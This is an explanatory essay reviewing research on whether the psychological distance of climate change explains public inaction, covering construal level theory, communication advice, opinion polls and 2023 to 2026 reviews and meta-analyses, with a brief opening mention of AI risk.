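# Psychological Distance as an Explanation of Climate Inaction, and What Its Weak Evidence Means for AI Risk

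## The claim that distance keeps people from acting on climate change

Psychological distance is how far something feels from oneself, here and now. It has been used to explain why the public doesn't act on climate change. On this explanation, people fail to act because they see climate change as a problem for the future, for other places or for other people, or as one that may never happen. Campaigners, psychologists and journalists have relied on this explanation since at least the mid-2010s, and researchers have spent more than a decade testing it. The same reasoning could be used to explain why the public seems calm about the risks of artificial intelligence, and how much weight it deserves there depends partly on how well it has held up for climate.

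The Guardian acted on this explanation in October 2019, when it told readers that it would use fewer photographs of polar bears. The bear had been the standard picture of global warming since the mid-2000s, when a stranded one appeared on the cover of Time. Fiona Shields, the Guardian's head of photography, wrote that such images "can seem remote and abstract", according to a history of the symbol by Grist, an environmental news site. The paper had taken advice from Climate Visuals, a programme of the British communication specialists Climate Outreach, and more than 20 Guardian staff attended a workshop described in Smith (2019), *How our Climate Visuals project is helping The Guardian rethink the images*. Climate Visuals generally advises replacing the bears with unposed pictures of local climate impacts, showing people the viewer can identify with (Climate Outreach, *Bringing climate change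 into the here and now*). By 2023 the BBC was reporting that floods and heatwaves had become the leading images of the crisis because they affect people directly, according to PetaPixel's *Polar Bear Photos Are Losing Their Power as Climate Change Visuals* (2023).

Distance was not the only objection to polar bear images. Audiences had also grown tired of them, and Climate Outreach concedes that the images did make people want to act, though more to help polar bears than to address the cause of the melting. Still, an editor who follows this advice and replaces a photo of an ice floe with one of a local heatwave is assuming that people will do more about climate change if it feels near.

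### The four dimensions of distance

Psychologists had the concept long before climate campaigners did. Wang, Hurlstone and colleagues, in *Construal Level Theory and Psychological Distancing*, trace it to the field theory of the psychologist Kurt Lewin, more than fifty years ago. Researchers now usually divide it into four dimensions:

- Temporal distance concerns when something happens. A person who expects serious warming only in her grandchildren's lifetime sees it as temporally distant.
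- Spatial distance concerns where. A Londoner who thinks first of Arctic ice places climate change far away.
- Social distance concerns to whom. The harm may seem to fall on strangers, or on animals, and not on family, friends or people like oneself.
- Hypothetical distance concerns whether it happens at all. It is large for someone who doubts the projections, and larger still for someone who doubts that the climate is changing.

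All four kinds of distance are perceptions. A family on a flood plain may still feel that climate change is remote. Researchers therefore have to ask people how distant it feels, and they have not settled on one way of asking. *Climate Change From a Distance* (Wang, Hurlstone and colleagues, 2019) used two scales with the same Australian respondents. On one, people rated their agreement with statements such as "Climate change will not change my life, or my family's lives anytime soon", which mixes temporal with social distance. On the other, they moved a slider to show when the impacts would occur, from "right now" to "in the very distant future".

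The dimensions of psychological distance tend to go together, since events in the far future also feel less certain. But an event can feel close on one dimension and distant on another. For example, a person may be sure that climate change is killing people today and equally sure that none of them live nearby.

### Construal level theory

Most of this research takes its theory from *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (Trope and Liberman, 2010). Trope and Liberman start from the observation that a person directly experiences only the self, here and now. Next year, another country, a stranger's point of view and an event that may not happen all have to be imagined, and they treat each as lying at some distance from that same reference point.

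Liberman and Trope's main proposal is that people picture a thing more abstractly the farther it is from direct experience. They call this mental picture a "construal". In a 1998 experiment, they asked people to imagine doing various things either next year or tomorrow. *Personal relevance affects the perceived immorality of politically-charged threats* reports that people tended to think of moving to a new flat next year as "starting a new life", and of moving tomorrow as packing boxes. Later researchers add that thinking about something in abstract terms can also make it feel farther away, as *From the perspective of the Construal Level Theory* explains.

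The theory also links how people picture an event to the choices they make. In an example from Wang and colleagues, someone deciding whether to attend a protest in a year will think about how much the cause matters to her, but if the protest is tomorrow, she may think about whether the place is easy to reach.

Construal level theory offers a mechanism by which distance could keep people from acting on climate change. People picture a distant problem vaguely, which gives them little idea of what to do about it. But the theory does not by itself predict inaction. Abstract thinking also keeps people's values and long-term goals in view and strengthens self-control, which should help with a problem that demands sacrifices now for benefits later. Wang and colleagues noted in 2019 that the theory can therefore predict either more action or less. Anyone who uses it to explain inaction must also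 assume that, for climate change, the loss of concrete detail discourages action more than the wider view encourages it.

### Four claims inside one explanation

The distance explanation contains four claims that people usually state as one, and each needs its own evidence.

1. The perception claim: people see climate change as distant.
2. The correlation claim: people who see it as more distant do less about it.
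3. The causal claim: the distance is what holds them back.
4. The intervention claim: presenting climate change as closer therefore raises action.

Researchers call the tactic of making climate change feel closer "proximising". "Action" here can mean what people do, what they say they intend to do, or which policies they support. A driver can support a carbon tax without driving less, so a result for one outcome does not necessarily apply to the others.

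Any claim on the list can hold while the next one fails. Imagine a town where most residents think the serious effects of warming are forty years away. A pollster who found this would have confirmed the perception claim for that town. Yet the few residents who expect trouble next summer may drive exactly as much as their neighbours, because there are no buses, and then the correlation claim is false. (The correlation claim can also hold without the perception claim. If one resident in ten sees climate change as distant, and that tenth does the least, distance and inaction go together, but distance explains little of the town's inaction as a whole.)

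It is harder to show that distance causes inaction than that the two are correlated. Wang and colleagues report that people who see climate change as distant are also much more likely to doubt that it exists, and they suggest that distance may sometimes be an expression of denial, in which people think climate change isn't real and won't affect them if it is. If so, making the problem seem closer would not reduce their scepticism. Acting on climate change could also change how distant it seems. Grist reports that Kris De Meyer, a researcher at King's College London, has argued that people who take action adjust their beliefs to fit what they are already doing. Someone who has paid for solar panels, for example, has a motive to think the problem is urgent.

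If distance does hold people back, reducing it would help, but a message meant to reduce it can still fail. A picture of a local flood may not make climate change feel any closer to the viewer. Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues (2024), in *"Going the distance"?*, note that experimenters who try to reduce the distance often fail to reduce it substantially. A message may also reduce the distance but provoke another reaction at the same time. Climate Outreach warns that pictures of local damage can leave people overwhelmed or numb. Wang and colleagues add that some people keep the problem distant to avoid guilt or fear, or to stay in step with their group, and may respond with outright denial when it is presented as close.

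For these reasons, a failed message is evidence mainly against the intervention claim. It is evidence against the causal claim only to the extent that the message made climate change feel closer and people still did no more about it. A successful message doesn't prove that distance was the obstacle, either. For example, a film about flooding in the viewer's own town might lead people to do more by frightening them or by showing them what their neighbours are doing.

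Surveys that Wang and colleagues published in 2019 gave some support to the correlation claim: Australians who felt climate change to be closer reported more engagement in environmentally friendly behaviour. But in an experiment with 319 people in the same study, the researchers varied how close in time climate change appeared, and making it seem closer did not increase action.

### How the explanation became standard advice

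Guides to climate communication seldom separate the claims. The Climate Council, an Australian organisation, published one titled "Relevant, immediate, local" in October 2014. Climate Outreach devoted a whole guide to psychological distance, and by January 2016 FDSD was recommending it to readers in *Managing the Psychological Distance of Climate Change*. The Australian Psychological Society's *Climate change communication* also lists "Make climate change here, now and for sure" as a key point, on the grounds that people are more likely to heed risks they see as relevant, personal and salient.

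The advice also reached climate scientists. A technical unit of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, commissioned Climate Outreach to write a handbook for IPCC authors, though the IPCC did not formally endorse it. In the handbook, *Principles for effective communication and public engagement on climate change*, Corner, Shaw and Clarke (2018) warn that talk of global averages and long-term trends makes "psychological distancing" easier, by which they mean dismissing climate change as a problem for the far future and for people who live far away. They recommend familiar examples, points of local interest and pictures of local impacts.

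Some of these guides were more cautious than the slogan. *Managing the psychological distance of climate change*, by Isaksson and Corner, already cautioned that the answer might not be as simple as talking about local effects instead of global ones. In the foreword to the IPCC handbook by Corner and colleagues, Roz Pidcock, head of communication for one of the IPCC's working groups, wrote only that for some people the abstract statistics of the climate debate can feel distant from daily life. The version of this phrase that Grist quoted in 2023 left out the statistics and said that people saw global warming itself as distant.

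The IPCC handbook and Climate Outreach's page on the "here and now" both support their remarks on distancing by citing "The Psychological Distance of Climate Change", a British survey by Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon. But more than half of the survey's respondents expected climate change to affect the area where they lived. Anne van Valkengoed, an environmental psychologist at the University of Groningen, told Grist that other writers often cite the paper as though it had found the opposite.

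Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) reviewed polls, surveys and experiments in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* and found little support for giving distance such a prominent role. They also reviewed communication guides and found advice to stress local impacts in guides for government workers, health experts, transport workers and even astronauts. Only 6 percent of the guides that gave this advice mentioned that it lacked solid evidence.

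The practice continued after their review. *Do we really think climate change is a distant threat?* (Reynolds, 2024), a digest for the British Psychological Society, still described many campaigns as built on reducing distance. Later that year, *Overcoming Psychological Distance in Sustainability Communication* (Waste Wiki, 2024), from York University in Canada, listed the four dimensions as barriers to engagement and recommended localising global issues to overcome them.

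Part of the explanation's appeal is that it is easy to tell. Ben Newell, a psychologist who has urged caution about it, admitted in The Conversation that he had often used it in talks and with journalists because it starts a conversation with audiences who are otherwise hard to reach. He warned against mistaking that narrative appeal for scientific support. He also said the explanation might do harm, because people who keep hearing that everyone else sees climate change as a future problem may see less reason to act now.

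### Reading the evidence

The correlation coefficient, *r*, measures how closely two scores move together. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relation. In the surveys, a negative *r* means that people who see climate change as more distant tend to act less. Experimenters compare groups instead, and often report *d*, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average, and *g* is *d* corrected for small samples. A *d* can be converted into an *r*, and in the experiments a positive *r* means that reducing distance raised action.

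Suppose an experimenter shows 100 people a film about heatwaves in their own city, shows 100 others an unrelated film, and asks everyone how strongly they support a carbon tax on a scale from 1 to 7. The heatwave group averages 4.3 and the other group 4.0, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The difference of 0.3 is a fifth of a standard deviation, so *d* is 0.2 and *r* is about 0.10. If the film had no effect, groups of this size would still differ by at least 0.3 in either direction about 16 times in 100, so the result is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

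If five teams run the same experiment and all get a *d* of 0.2, a vote count and a meta-analysis can lead to opposite conclusions. A vote count is a review that counts how many studies found a statistically significant effect, without pooling their sizes. Here the count is zero out of five, so the film looks useless. A meta-analysis pools the effect sizes statistically, which gives an effect of 0.2 with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.08 to 0.32. That effect is small but hard to attribute to chance.

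Suppose instead that the five results were 0.6, 0.4, 0, 0 and 0. The average is still 0.2, but no team found that value, and the results differ by more than chance would easily produce. This suggests that the true effects vary, which statisticians call heterogeneity, and a sensible reader would look for what the two successful films had in common. Publication bias is the distortion caused by publishing positive results more often than null ones. If the three zeros were never published, the average of the published studies would be 0.5.

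The best-known summary of experiments on distance before 2026 was a vote count by van Valkengoed and colleagues, who reported that 25 of 30 studies failed to show that reducing distance increased engagement. That tally could come from messages that do nothing, or from a small effect that most of the studies had too few participants to detect. The review was systematic but did not pool the effects, although an agency report in the Malay Mail called it "a recent meta-analysis". Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Does psychological distance to climate change affect climate action?* that the field had several systematic reviews but still no quantitative synthesis. They pooled the results and found an *r* of −.24 for the surveys and .03 for the experiments, with considerable heterogeneity in both. The experimental figure corresponds to a *d* of about 0.06, less than a third of the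 effect of the imaginary heatwave film.

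## Whether people see climate change as distant

If most people already feel that climate change is happening now and close to home, distance can hold back only the minority who don't. Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute checked this in their 2023 review by collecting 27 opinion polls with representative samples, from places including China, the United States, Britain, Australia and the European Union. According to their colleagues at EP Groningen, they looked for four things in the polls:

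- whether people thought climate change was happening now or in the future
- whether they thought it was affecting their own area or places far away
- whether they expected it to affect them or their families
- whether they had already experienced its consequences

Timing and place are the temporal and spatial dimensions of distance. Personal risk and personal experience come closest to the social dimension.

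Reynolds reports that 12 of the 27 polls showed consistent majorities who believed that climate change was already occurring, or would occur within a few years, both in their country and in their local area. The other 15 did not necessarily show the opposite, because they may have covered harm or experience but not timing. In UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'*, Ben Newell points out that almost half of American respondents already held this belief in 1997.

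Answers about personal experience varied much more. In one poll, 82 percent of Europeans, 76 percent of Americans and 98 percent of Chinese respondents said climate change was affecting their everyday life. In a British poll, only 21 percent believed it had already affected them significantly. The word "significantly" probably accounts for much of the difference. Someone who now needs a fan in her bedroom every August has noticed an effect on her everyday life but might not call it significant.

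The Australian surveys by Wang and colleagues covered all four dimensions, including the hypothetical one. On each, respondents most often disagreed that climate change is distant, but most of those who disagreed did so only mildly. About as many respondents chose "neither agree nor disagree" as "strongly disagree".

### What "a very serious threat" measures

The two largest polls in the review seem to show something different, since only 41 percent of respondents in each called climate change a very serious threat to their country. The polls are the 2019 and 2021 editions of the World Risk Poll, which Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, runs with the polling company Gallup. Reynolds describes the two polls as having 100,000 participants in 121 countries. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Risk in the Covid age* (2024), the pollsters interviewed 125,911 people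 in 121 countries in 2021, but the 2019 edition covered 142 countries.

The 41 percent figure reflects how serious people expect climate change to be, not how distant they think it is. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Alone together* (2026) reports that pollsters asked respondents to rate the threat to their own country over the next 20 years as "very serious", "somewhat serious" or none at all. Because the question fixed the place and the period, respondents judged only how bad the threat was. Someone who thinks the climate is already changing around them, but expects the changes to stay mild, would answer "somewhat serious", while someone who expects nothing for fifteen years and then a catastrophe could answer "very serious".

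The 41 percent is therefore not evidence for or against the majorities on timing and place. To judge whether people see climate change as distant, it makes more sense to include those who answered "somewhat serious", since they too expect a threat to their own country within 20 years. That brings the total to 69 percent in 2019 and 67 percent in 2021. Even this is weak evidence that people see climate change as close, because a threat that arrives in 20 years is still fairly distant.

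The 2025 edition, with more than 143,000 interviews in 140 countries and territories, had almost the same share of "very serious" answers, 40 percent. Another 35 percent answered "somewhat serious", which brought the total to 75 percent, the highest so far. Much of the rise came from a drop in "don't know" answers, from 19 percent in 2021 to 11 percent. In high-income countries, the "very serious" share fell below half for the first time, to 49 percent. In eight of them, including the United Kingdom, Spain and Canada, it had dropped by at least 10 points since 2023. The answers don't show whether people in those countries now see climate change as more distant or just less serious.

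Polls in China suggest that people can feel close to climate change without thinking it very dangerous. In the earlier poll, nearly all Chinese respondents said climate change was affecting their everyday life. In 2025, only 23 percent called it a very serious threat to their country, though another 61 percent called it somewhat serious. The comparison is imperfect because the two polls had different samples in different years.

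### Polls from 2025 and 2026

In the spring of 2026, the share of Americans who saw climate change as a present problem differed across three polls that asked about it in different ways. Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* reports that 61 percent of adults in March said the effects of global warming had already begun. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026) reports that in a survey of 3,524 adults the same month, roughly three-quarters said climate change was causing at least some harm to the country. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), from the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University, reports that 47 percent of 1,068 adults surveyed in April thought global warming was harming people in the United States "right now".

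Opinion is unlikely to have moved that much in two months. Some people presumably think the effects have begun but have not yet hurt anyone, which would explain why Gallup's figure is higher than Yale's. Pew asked how much harm climate change was causing, and people who would hesitate to give a date may have been willing to choose "some". So the share of Americans who see climate change as a present problem can be slightly less than half, a modest majority or a large majority, depending on the question.

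Relatively few Americans expect the effects of climate change to begin in the future. In Gallup's poll, 10 percent expected them to begin later in their lifetime and 12 percent after it. Another 14 percent said they would never happen. Among Republicans, 36 percent said "never" and only 28 percent said the effects had begun, compared with 82 percent of Democrats. The claim that people see climate change as distant thus fits Republicans much better than Americans in general, but Republicans who see it as distant most often doubt that it will have effects at all. Telling these people that the effects will come sooner than they think does not address that doubt.

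Fewer Americans expect global warming to seriously affect them than say its effects have begun. Gallup found that 45 percent thought it would seriously affect them or their way of life during their lifetime, up from 25 percent in 1997 but slightly down from 48 percent in 2025. Since 61 percent said the effects had begun, at least 16 percent of Americans think global warming is under way but do not expect it to seriously affect them in their lifetime.

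Two other American surveys, the Yale and George Mason survey and a December 2025 survey of 1,126 people, asked each respondent about harm to several groups. YouGov reported the second in *Americans are more likely to think climate change will be harmful to the world than to them personally*.

| Who or what will suffer harm | Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University: a great deal or a moderate amount | YouGov: a large amount, in the next 50 years |
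|---|---|---|
| Future generations | 68% | not asked |
| People in developing countries | 62% | not asked |
| The world | not asked | 41% |
| The United States | 58% | 34% |
| The local community | 51% | 21% |
| The respondent's family | 49% | not asked |
| The respondent | 45% | 16% |

In both surveys, more people expect climate change to harm their country than their community, and the fewest expect it to harm them personally. The shares are much lower in YouGov's survey, probably because it counted only large amounts of harm. EP Groningen shows how much the cutoff matters in a worldwide study by the Yale programme. A world map from that study showed only the people who expected "a great deal" of personal harm, but those who expected at least "a moderate amount" were a majority in most regions.

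European surveys differ in a similar way. In early 2025 the European Commission interviewed people in person across the European Union, and 85 percent described climate change as a serious problem. Only 38 percent felt personally exposed to environmental and climate risks, according to *Climate change*, a summary by the Swiss Academy of Sciences (SCNAT). Yet in an online survey of more than 27,000 people in 27 European countries the same year, four out of five said they had already experienced climate impacts, according to the European Environment Agency's *Overheated and underprepared* (2026). People who have experienced impacts such as heatwaves evidently do not always feel exposed to future ones.

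People also seldom name climate change as the greatest risk to them personally. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Focus on fossil fuel dependency and perceptions of climate change* reports that only 3 percent did so in the 2021 World Risk Poll. In 2025 climate change still ranked behind road accidents, crime, health and the economy. This need not mean that it feels distant, since a cyclist in a busy city can think that climate change is happening around her and still worry more about lorries.

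The 2025 World Risk Poll may also help explain why people find the distance explanation so plausible. It included a question about how most other people in the respondent's country saw the threat. In Portugal, 66 percent of respondents called climate change a very serious threat, but only 24 percent thought most other people in the country would say so. In the United States, the figures were 51 and 10 percent. Lloyd's Register Foundation treats such gaps as underestimates of public concern. That is fair for Portugal, but across high-income countries only 49 percent called the threat very serious, so a respondent who said that most people did not see it that way was narrowly right.

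### The gap between one's own risk and other people's

The best evidence that some distance remains comes from studies in which people compare their own risk with that of others. Magnus Bergquist, Isak Sandlund and Pär Bjälkebring pooled 83 such studies, with more than 70,000 participants in 17 countries, in a meta-analysis in *Nature Sustainability*. The University of Gothenburg's *Most people believe climate change primarily affects others* (January 2026) reports the main result, a self-other gap in which 65 percent of participants rated their own risk from climate change as lower than other people's.

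The 65 percent measures how common the gap is, not how wide it is. A person who puts her own risk at 6 out of 10 and everyone else's at 7 counts as much as one who answers 1 and 9. But in 81 of the 83 studies, people tended to rate their own risk lower than other people's or lower than average, both for extreme weather and for climate risks in general. If people had no tendency either way, about half the studies should have leaned in the other direction.

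The gap was largest when people compared themselves with others in general, such as fellow citizens or all of humanity. It was also larger in countries that face less climate risk overall. The gap appeared in Europe, the United States and Asia, and was largest among Europeans.

Both exceptions were studies of farmers, one in China and one in South Korea, who had directly suffered the consequences of climate change. Bjälkebring takes this as a sign that direct experience reduces the gap. That may be right, but two studies are limited evidence, and farmers differ from other people in more than their experience. Their income depends on the weather, so they may have rated their own risk as no lower than other people's because it was no lower. *Values interact with psychological distance and eco-anxiety to promote climate engagement* reports that the gap has persisted in the United States even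 though communities across the country have felt considerable impacts.

These findings are compatible with the polls on timing and place. A retired teacher in Madrid might know that heatwaves are killing people in Spain this summer. If a pollster asked her when and where climate change is happening, she would say "now" and "here". But she has air conditioning and thinks of the victims as older and poorer than she is, so she rates her own risk as lower than that of other Spaniards. She sees climate change as close in time and space but less close socially. If the distance explanation applies to her at all, it applies only in the narrower sense that she expects the harm to fall mainly on other people.

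### Whether the gap is a mistake

The studies did not measure anyone's actual risk, so the gap does not prove that people underestimate their own. Bergquist says the researchers cannot tell whether individual assessments are too optimistic.

Most people can have a below-average risk. Suppose a village has ten houses. Two stand by the river and have a 50 percent chance of flooding in the next thirty years, and the eight on the hill have a 5 percent chance. The average risk is 14 percent, so the eight owners on the hill would be correct to say that their own risk is lower than average. The steps in the American surveys may partly have the same explanation. If global warming will seriously harm one American in ten, everyone could be right that it will harm Americans, and nine in ten could also be right that it won't seriously harm them personally.

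The comparison group raises a similar problem. A Dane who thinks she is safer from climate change than humanity as a whole is very probably right, since many people live in hotter and poorer countries. So some of what the University of Gothenburg describes as distortion, such as the larger gap in low-risk countries, would also appear if people judged their risk accurately.

This defence has limits, because if a representative sample of Danes rated their own risk, on average, as lower than the average Dane's, they could not all be right. Even then, nobody could tell from the ratings alone which of them were wrong, or whether they were underestimating their own risk or overestimating other Danes' risk.

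Bergquist warns that the gap could "in the worst case" slow both mitigation (action to limit climate change) and adaptation (action to cope with its effects). This worry is reasonable, but comparing risk ratings does not test it, and it is more plausible for adaptation. A homeowner who expects floods to hit other people has little reason to buy flood barriers, but he may still vote for a carbon tax because he cares about the people who will be flooded. Reynolds reports evidence of such support from the 2023 review. Some respondents expected serious consequences for society but only weak ones for themselves, and this combination predicted strong support for climate policy, particularly when they thought developing countries would suffer.

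## Perceived distance and climate action in surveys

The polls show how distant climate change seems to people, but not whether those who see it as more distant do less about it. To test this, researchers ask the same people how distant climate change seems and what climate action they take, intend to take or support, then check whether the two sets of answers are correlated.

### The 2010 British survey

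The British survey that the IPCC handbook cites was an early attempt at this comparison. Ipsos MORI interviewed 1,822 people aged 15 or over in England, Scotland and Wales between January and March 2010. *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change* (Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2012) used their responses to examine which kinds of distance were associated with concern about climate change, and which with willingness to act on it.

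For spatial distance, respondents said whether they agreed that climate change was likely to affect their local area, and whether it would mostly affect areas far away. For social distance, they said whether it would have a big impact on "people like me", and whether it would mostly affect developing countries. For temporal distance, they said when they thought Britain would start feeling the effects.

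Hypothetical distance was harder to measure. The researchers built a scale from four questions: whether climate change was really happening, whether humans were causing it, whether people exaggerated its seriousness, and whether most scientists agreed about the cause. They had also asked whether the effects of climate change were uncertain, and 70 percent of respondents agreed, but the researchers left that question out because the answers were only weakly related to the other four. The resulting scale mostly measured scepticism, so a person who fully accepts climate science but has no idea what it means for her town would score low on hypothetical distance.

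The survey had two outcomes. Concern was the average of answers to three questions. Action was measured with a single statement, "I am prepared to greatly reduce my energy use to help tackle climate change", which captures stated willingness rather than behavior.

The table below gives standardised regression coefficients. A coefficient of −.30 means that when two people differ by one standard deviation on one kind of distance and match on the other five, the one who feels more distant scores on average 0.3 standard deviations lower on the outcome.

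| Kind of distance | Concern | Preparedness to reduce energy use |
|---|---|---|
| My local area is unlikely to be affected | −.18 | −.10 |
| Little impact on people like me | −.30 | −.19 |
| Britain will feel the effects later | −.12 | −.08 |
| Doubt about climate change | −.35 | −.18 |
| Mostly affects areas far away | no clear link | no clear link |
| Mostly affects developing countries | no clear link | +.08 |

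Four of the six measures fit the distance explanation, but they predict concern much better than action. Together, all six accounted for 54 percent of the variation in concern but only 18 percent of the variation in preparedness.

Some of the link between distance and concern may come from the wording of the questions. One of the three concern questions asked how worried people were about effects on them personally. Someone who has just said that climate change will have little impact on people like him can hardly say he is very worried about its impact on himself. Spence and colleagues acknowledge that concern and distance may overlap. Sinclair et al. (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, cite other evidence that people who see climate change as a socially distant problem report lower concern and less support for climate policy. But a person can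 be very worried about climate change and do nothing about it, so results on concern cannot substitute for results on action.

The last row of the table is evidence against the distance explanation. People who thought climate change would mostly affect developing countries were slightly more prepared to cut their energy use, even after the researchers accounted for concern. Spence and colleagues suggest that thinking about distant countries may help people gain perspective on their own actions, in line with construal level theory. A simpler explanation is that some people want to cut emissions because they think others will suffer. This would also fit the polls in which people who expected harm mainly to society supported climate policy.

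The statement about developing countries may not measure distance in the same sense as the others. Answers to it had almost no correlation with answers about people like oneself (−.01), the timing of effects (−.04) or doubt about climate change (−.01), but they did correlate with the belief that climate change would mostly affect areas far away (.45). British respondents seem to have treated whether climate change would reach them and whether it would be worse elsewhere as separate questions. Someone who expects it to be worse elsewhere can still expect it to reach them, and only people who don't expect it to reach them see it as distant in the sense that worries campaigners.

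Spence and colleagues also combined the distance questions into a single scale. Their figures imply a correlation of roughly −.38 between this scale and preparedness. When they added concern to the analysis, the link between distance and preparedness shrank by about three-quarters. This is consistent with the idea that feeling close to climate change makes people worried, and worry makes them willing to act. But everyone answered all the questions in one interview, and the researchers warn that such data can't identify causes.

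The publicity for the study was less careful. In the University of Nottingham's *Climate change message needs to be closer to home to hit home*, Spence said that climate change was abstract and that people would be "more likely to act sustainably" if it were made more real for them. The paper itself recommended talking about distant impacts as well as local ones.

### What the early reviews could establish

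Maiella, La Malva and colleagues (2020), in *The Psychological Distance and Climate Change*, reviewed 19 of the 253 articles they found by searching five databases for work published up to November 2019. They concluded that people are generally more inclined to act when climate change seems close and concrete. But in some studies people saw it as real and tangible and did not act, and in others they acted even though it seemed remote.

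It is hard to conclude more than that from the review because its 19 articles differ so much. They include interviews with 36 Germans, questionnaires, and experiments that showed people different messages. One of the larger studies covered 5,815 New Zealanders and used census geography to work out how far each lived from the coast. That is physical distance, which may have little to do with how distant climate change feels. The reviewers also excluded papers that considered further psychological variables alongside distance. Those were the papers most likely to show whether distance still mattered after accounting for people's values or beliefs.

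Keller, Marsh and colleagues (2022), in *A systematic review of the psychological distance of climate change*, reviewed a broader set of studies. They last searched in April 2021 and included 73 records (articles and theses) containing 84 studies. Of these, 51 were experiments and 33 measured distance at a single point in time. Of those 33, 25 used questionnaires suitable for calculating correlations. Thirteen of the 25 came from Europe, North America or Australia, five from East Asia, three from the Middle East, and two each from Africa and from Central or South America.

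The most useful finding is that the questionnaires had little in common. Almost half measured all four dimensions of psychological distance, eight measured two or three, and four measured only one. More than half of the studies merged several dimensions into a single score, while others analysed each separately. Some researchers asked about a specific number of years and others about "the distant future", which could mean 2040 to one respondent and 2200 to another.

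Several questionnaires asked whether the effects of climate change would occur mostly nearby or mostly far away. Keller and colleagues point out that this question doesn't suit a person who expects effects in both places. She feels close to climate change but disagrees that its effects are mostly nearby, so the questionnaire may record her as distant.

Merging the dimensions of distance into one score can also hide what people believe. In one study in the review, children sent questions about climate change to a panel of experts, and they tended to place present effects farther away than future ones. Suppose a child thinks that climate change is hurting people in Africa now and will reach her own town in thirty years. The harm in Africa is close to her in time but distant in place, while the harm to her town is close in place but distant in time. Averaging her answers on time and place would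 put her in the middle of the scale, along with children who have no view.

People also shift between treating climate change as near and as distant. In several studies that Keller and colleagues reviewed, interviewees connected local effects with global ones, and present effects with future ones, in the same conversation. Some residents of a flood-prone area deliberately distanced themselves from climate change because its consequences felt overwhelming. A questionnaire answered once measures only part of this.

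A recent Turkish survey shows what poor measurement does to the numbers. Karasu, Kanık and colleagues (2026), in *Close or Distant?*, put the four British statements about place and people to 955 adults and merged the answers into one score. They also asked how often people did eight things such as saving energy, using public transport and avoiding food waste. The correlation between distance and this self-reported behaviour was about −.31. (The paper prints it as a positive number, apparently because higher scores on its scale mean that climate change feels closer.)

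However, the four statements did not measure the same thing very consistently. Their reliability, a measure of this consistency, was only .58, and researchers usually want at least .70. The British answers from 2010 imply almost the same figure, about .56, because answers to the statement about developing countries were only weakly related to answers to the one about people like oneself. Random noise in a scale makes any real association look weaker. When Karasu and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for this noise, the link between distance and behaviour strengthened from −.31 to −.46.

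A further model also included social norms (what people think others do and expect) and personal norms (how far they feel morally obliged to act). Distance then had no significant direct link with behaviour, and the whole association was indirect, through the norms. This result needs confirmation, because the model put the link between closeness and personal norms at .93, which would make them almost the same thing, although their simple correlation was .34. The sample also came from personal networks and other convenient sources, so it may not represent Turkish adults in general.

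### The vote count of 2023

In a 2023 review, Van Valkengoed and colleagues found that only 9 of 26 correlational studies showed the expected association, in which people who saw climate change as more distant did less about it. They concluded that seeing it as more distant "does not necessarily result in less climate action".

As Reynolds describes the review, some of the other 17 studies found no relationship, and some found different results for different elements of distance within the same sample. Others found that people who saw climate change as more distant did more about it.

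Like any vote count, the tally leaves out how strong the association was. To find that out, someone had to pool the correlations.

### The 2026 meta-analysis

In the *Journal of Environmental Psychology*, Langlais and colleagues published separate meta-analyses of surveys and experiments. The outcome in both was climate action rather than concern.

They preregistered the work, putting their plan on record before the analysis. This matters in a field with so many scales and outcomes, because a researcher who can choose afterwards which studies to compare, and on what basis, will usually find some comparison that supports a favourite theory.

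The survey half covered 40 studies with 36,305 participants. It included 82 effect sizes, since a single survey can measure more than one kind of distance or action. The pooled correlation between perceived distance and climate action was −.24. Tests for publication bias did not change the conclusion, so unpublished null findings are unlikely to explain the result.

Heterogeneity was high, so the −.24 is an average of true correlations that vary considerably across studies. For example, if their standard deviation were .15, about two-thirds would lie between −.39 and −.09, and about one in twenty would be positive. A single study that finds no correlation, or even a positive one, is therefore not very surprising.

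The researchers had planned to test several possible reasons for the variation, which statisticians call moderators:

- Publication status. If journals preferred striking results, published studies would show a stronger correlation than unpublished ones.
- Risk of bias, a rating of how likely a study's methods are to have distorted its result. If poor studies were driving the average, they would show a stronger correlation than good ones.
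- Vulnerability to climate change. Distance might matter less where the danger is plain to everyone.
- Year of data collection. The association might have weakened or strengthened as floods and heatwaves became more common.
- Type of action, either mitigation or adaptation.

The first four moderators did not account for the heterogeneity, which is mildly reassuring because it gives no sign that weak methods produced the association. With only 40 studies, though, a moderator has to make a fairly large difference to be detectable.

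The association was stronger for mitigation than for adaptation, even though a homeowner who expects floods to hit only other people has more reason to skip flood barriers than to oppose a carbon tax. Maiella and colleagues also list a study of 162 Californian farmers designed to show that worries about the local climate lead farmers to adapt, while beliefs and worries about the global climate lead them to cut emissions.

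A possible explanation is that many distance scales partly measure doubt about climate change, as the British one did. A farmer who thinks global warming is a hoax has no reason to reduce his emissions, but he may still install better irrigation after three dry summers because he needs the water. If this is right, the stronger result for mitigation reflects disbelief in climate change more than a feeling of distance from it. Langlais and colleagues do report that the strength of the association depended on the scale and dimensions researchers used, but this result is tentative because the analysis was exploratory and not planned in advance.

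### How strong a correlation of −.24 is

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one score that the other can predict. With a correlation of −.24, perceived distance predicts about 6 percent of the variation in how much people in a survey do about climate change. The other 94 percent comes from everything else, such as income, habits, political views, access to a bus, and measurement error.

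A correlation of −.24 makes a visible difference in a large group. Suppose 100 people feel closer to climate change than the typical person and 100 feel more distant. If scores follow the usual bell curve, about 58 of the closer group will do more about climate change than the typical person, compared with about 42 of the more distant group. Someone guessing which of two strangers did more for the climate would be right somewhat more often than chance by picking the one who felt closer to climate change, but would still often be wrong.

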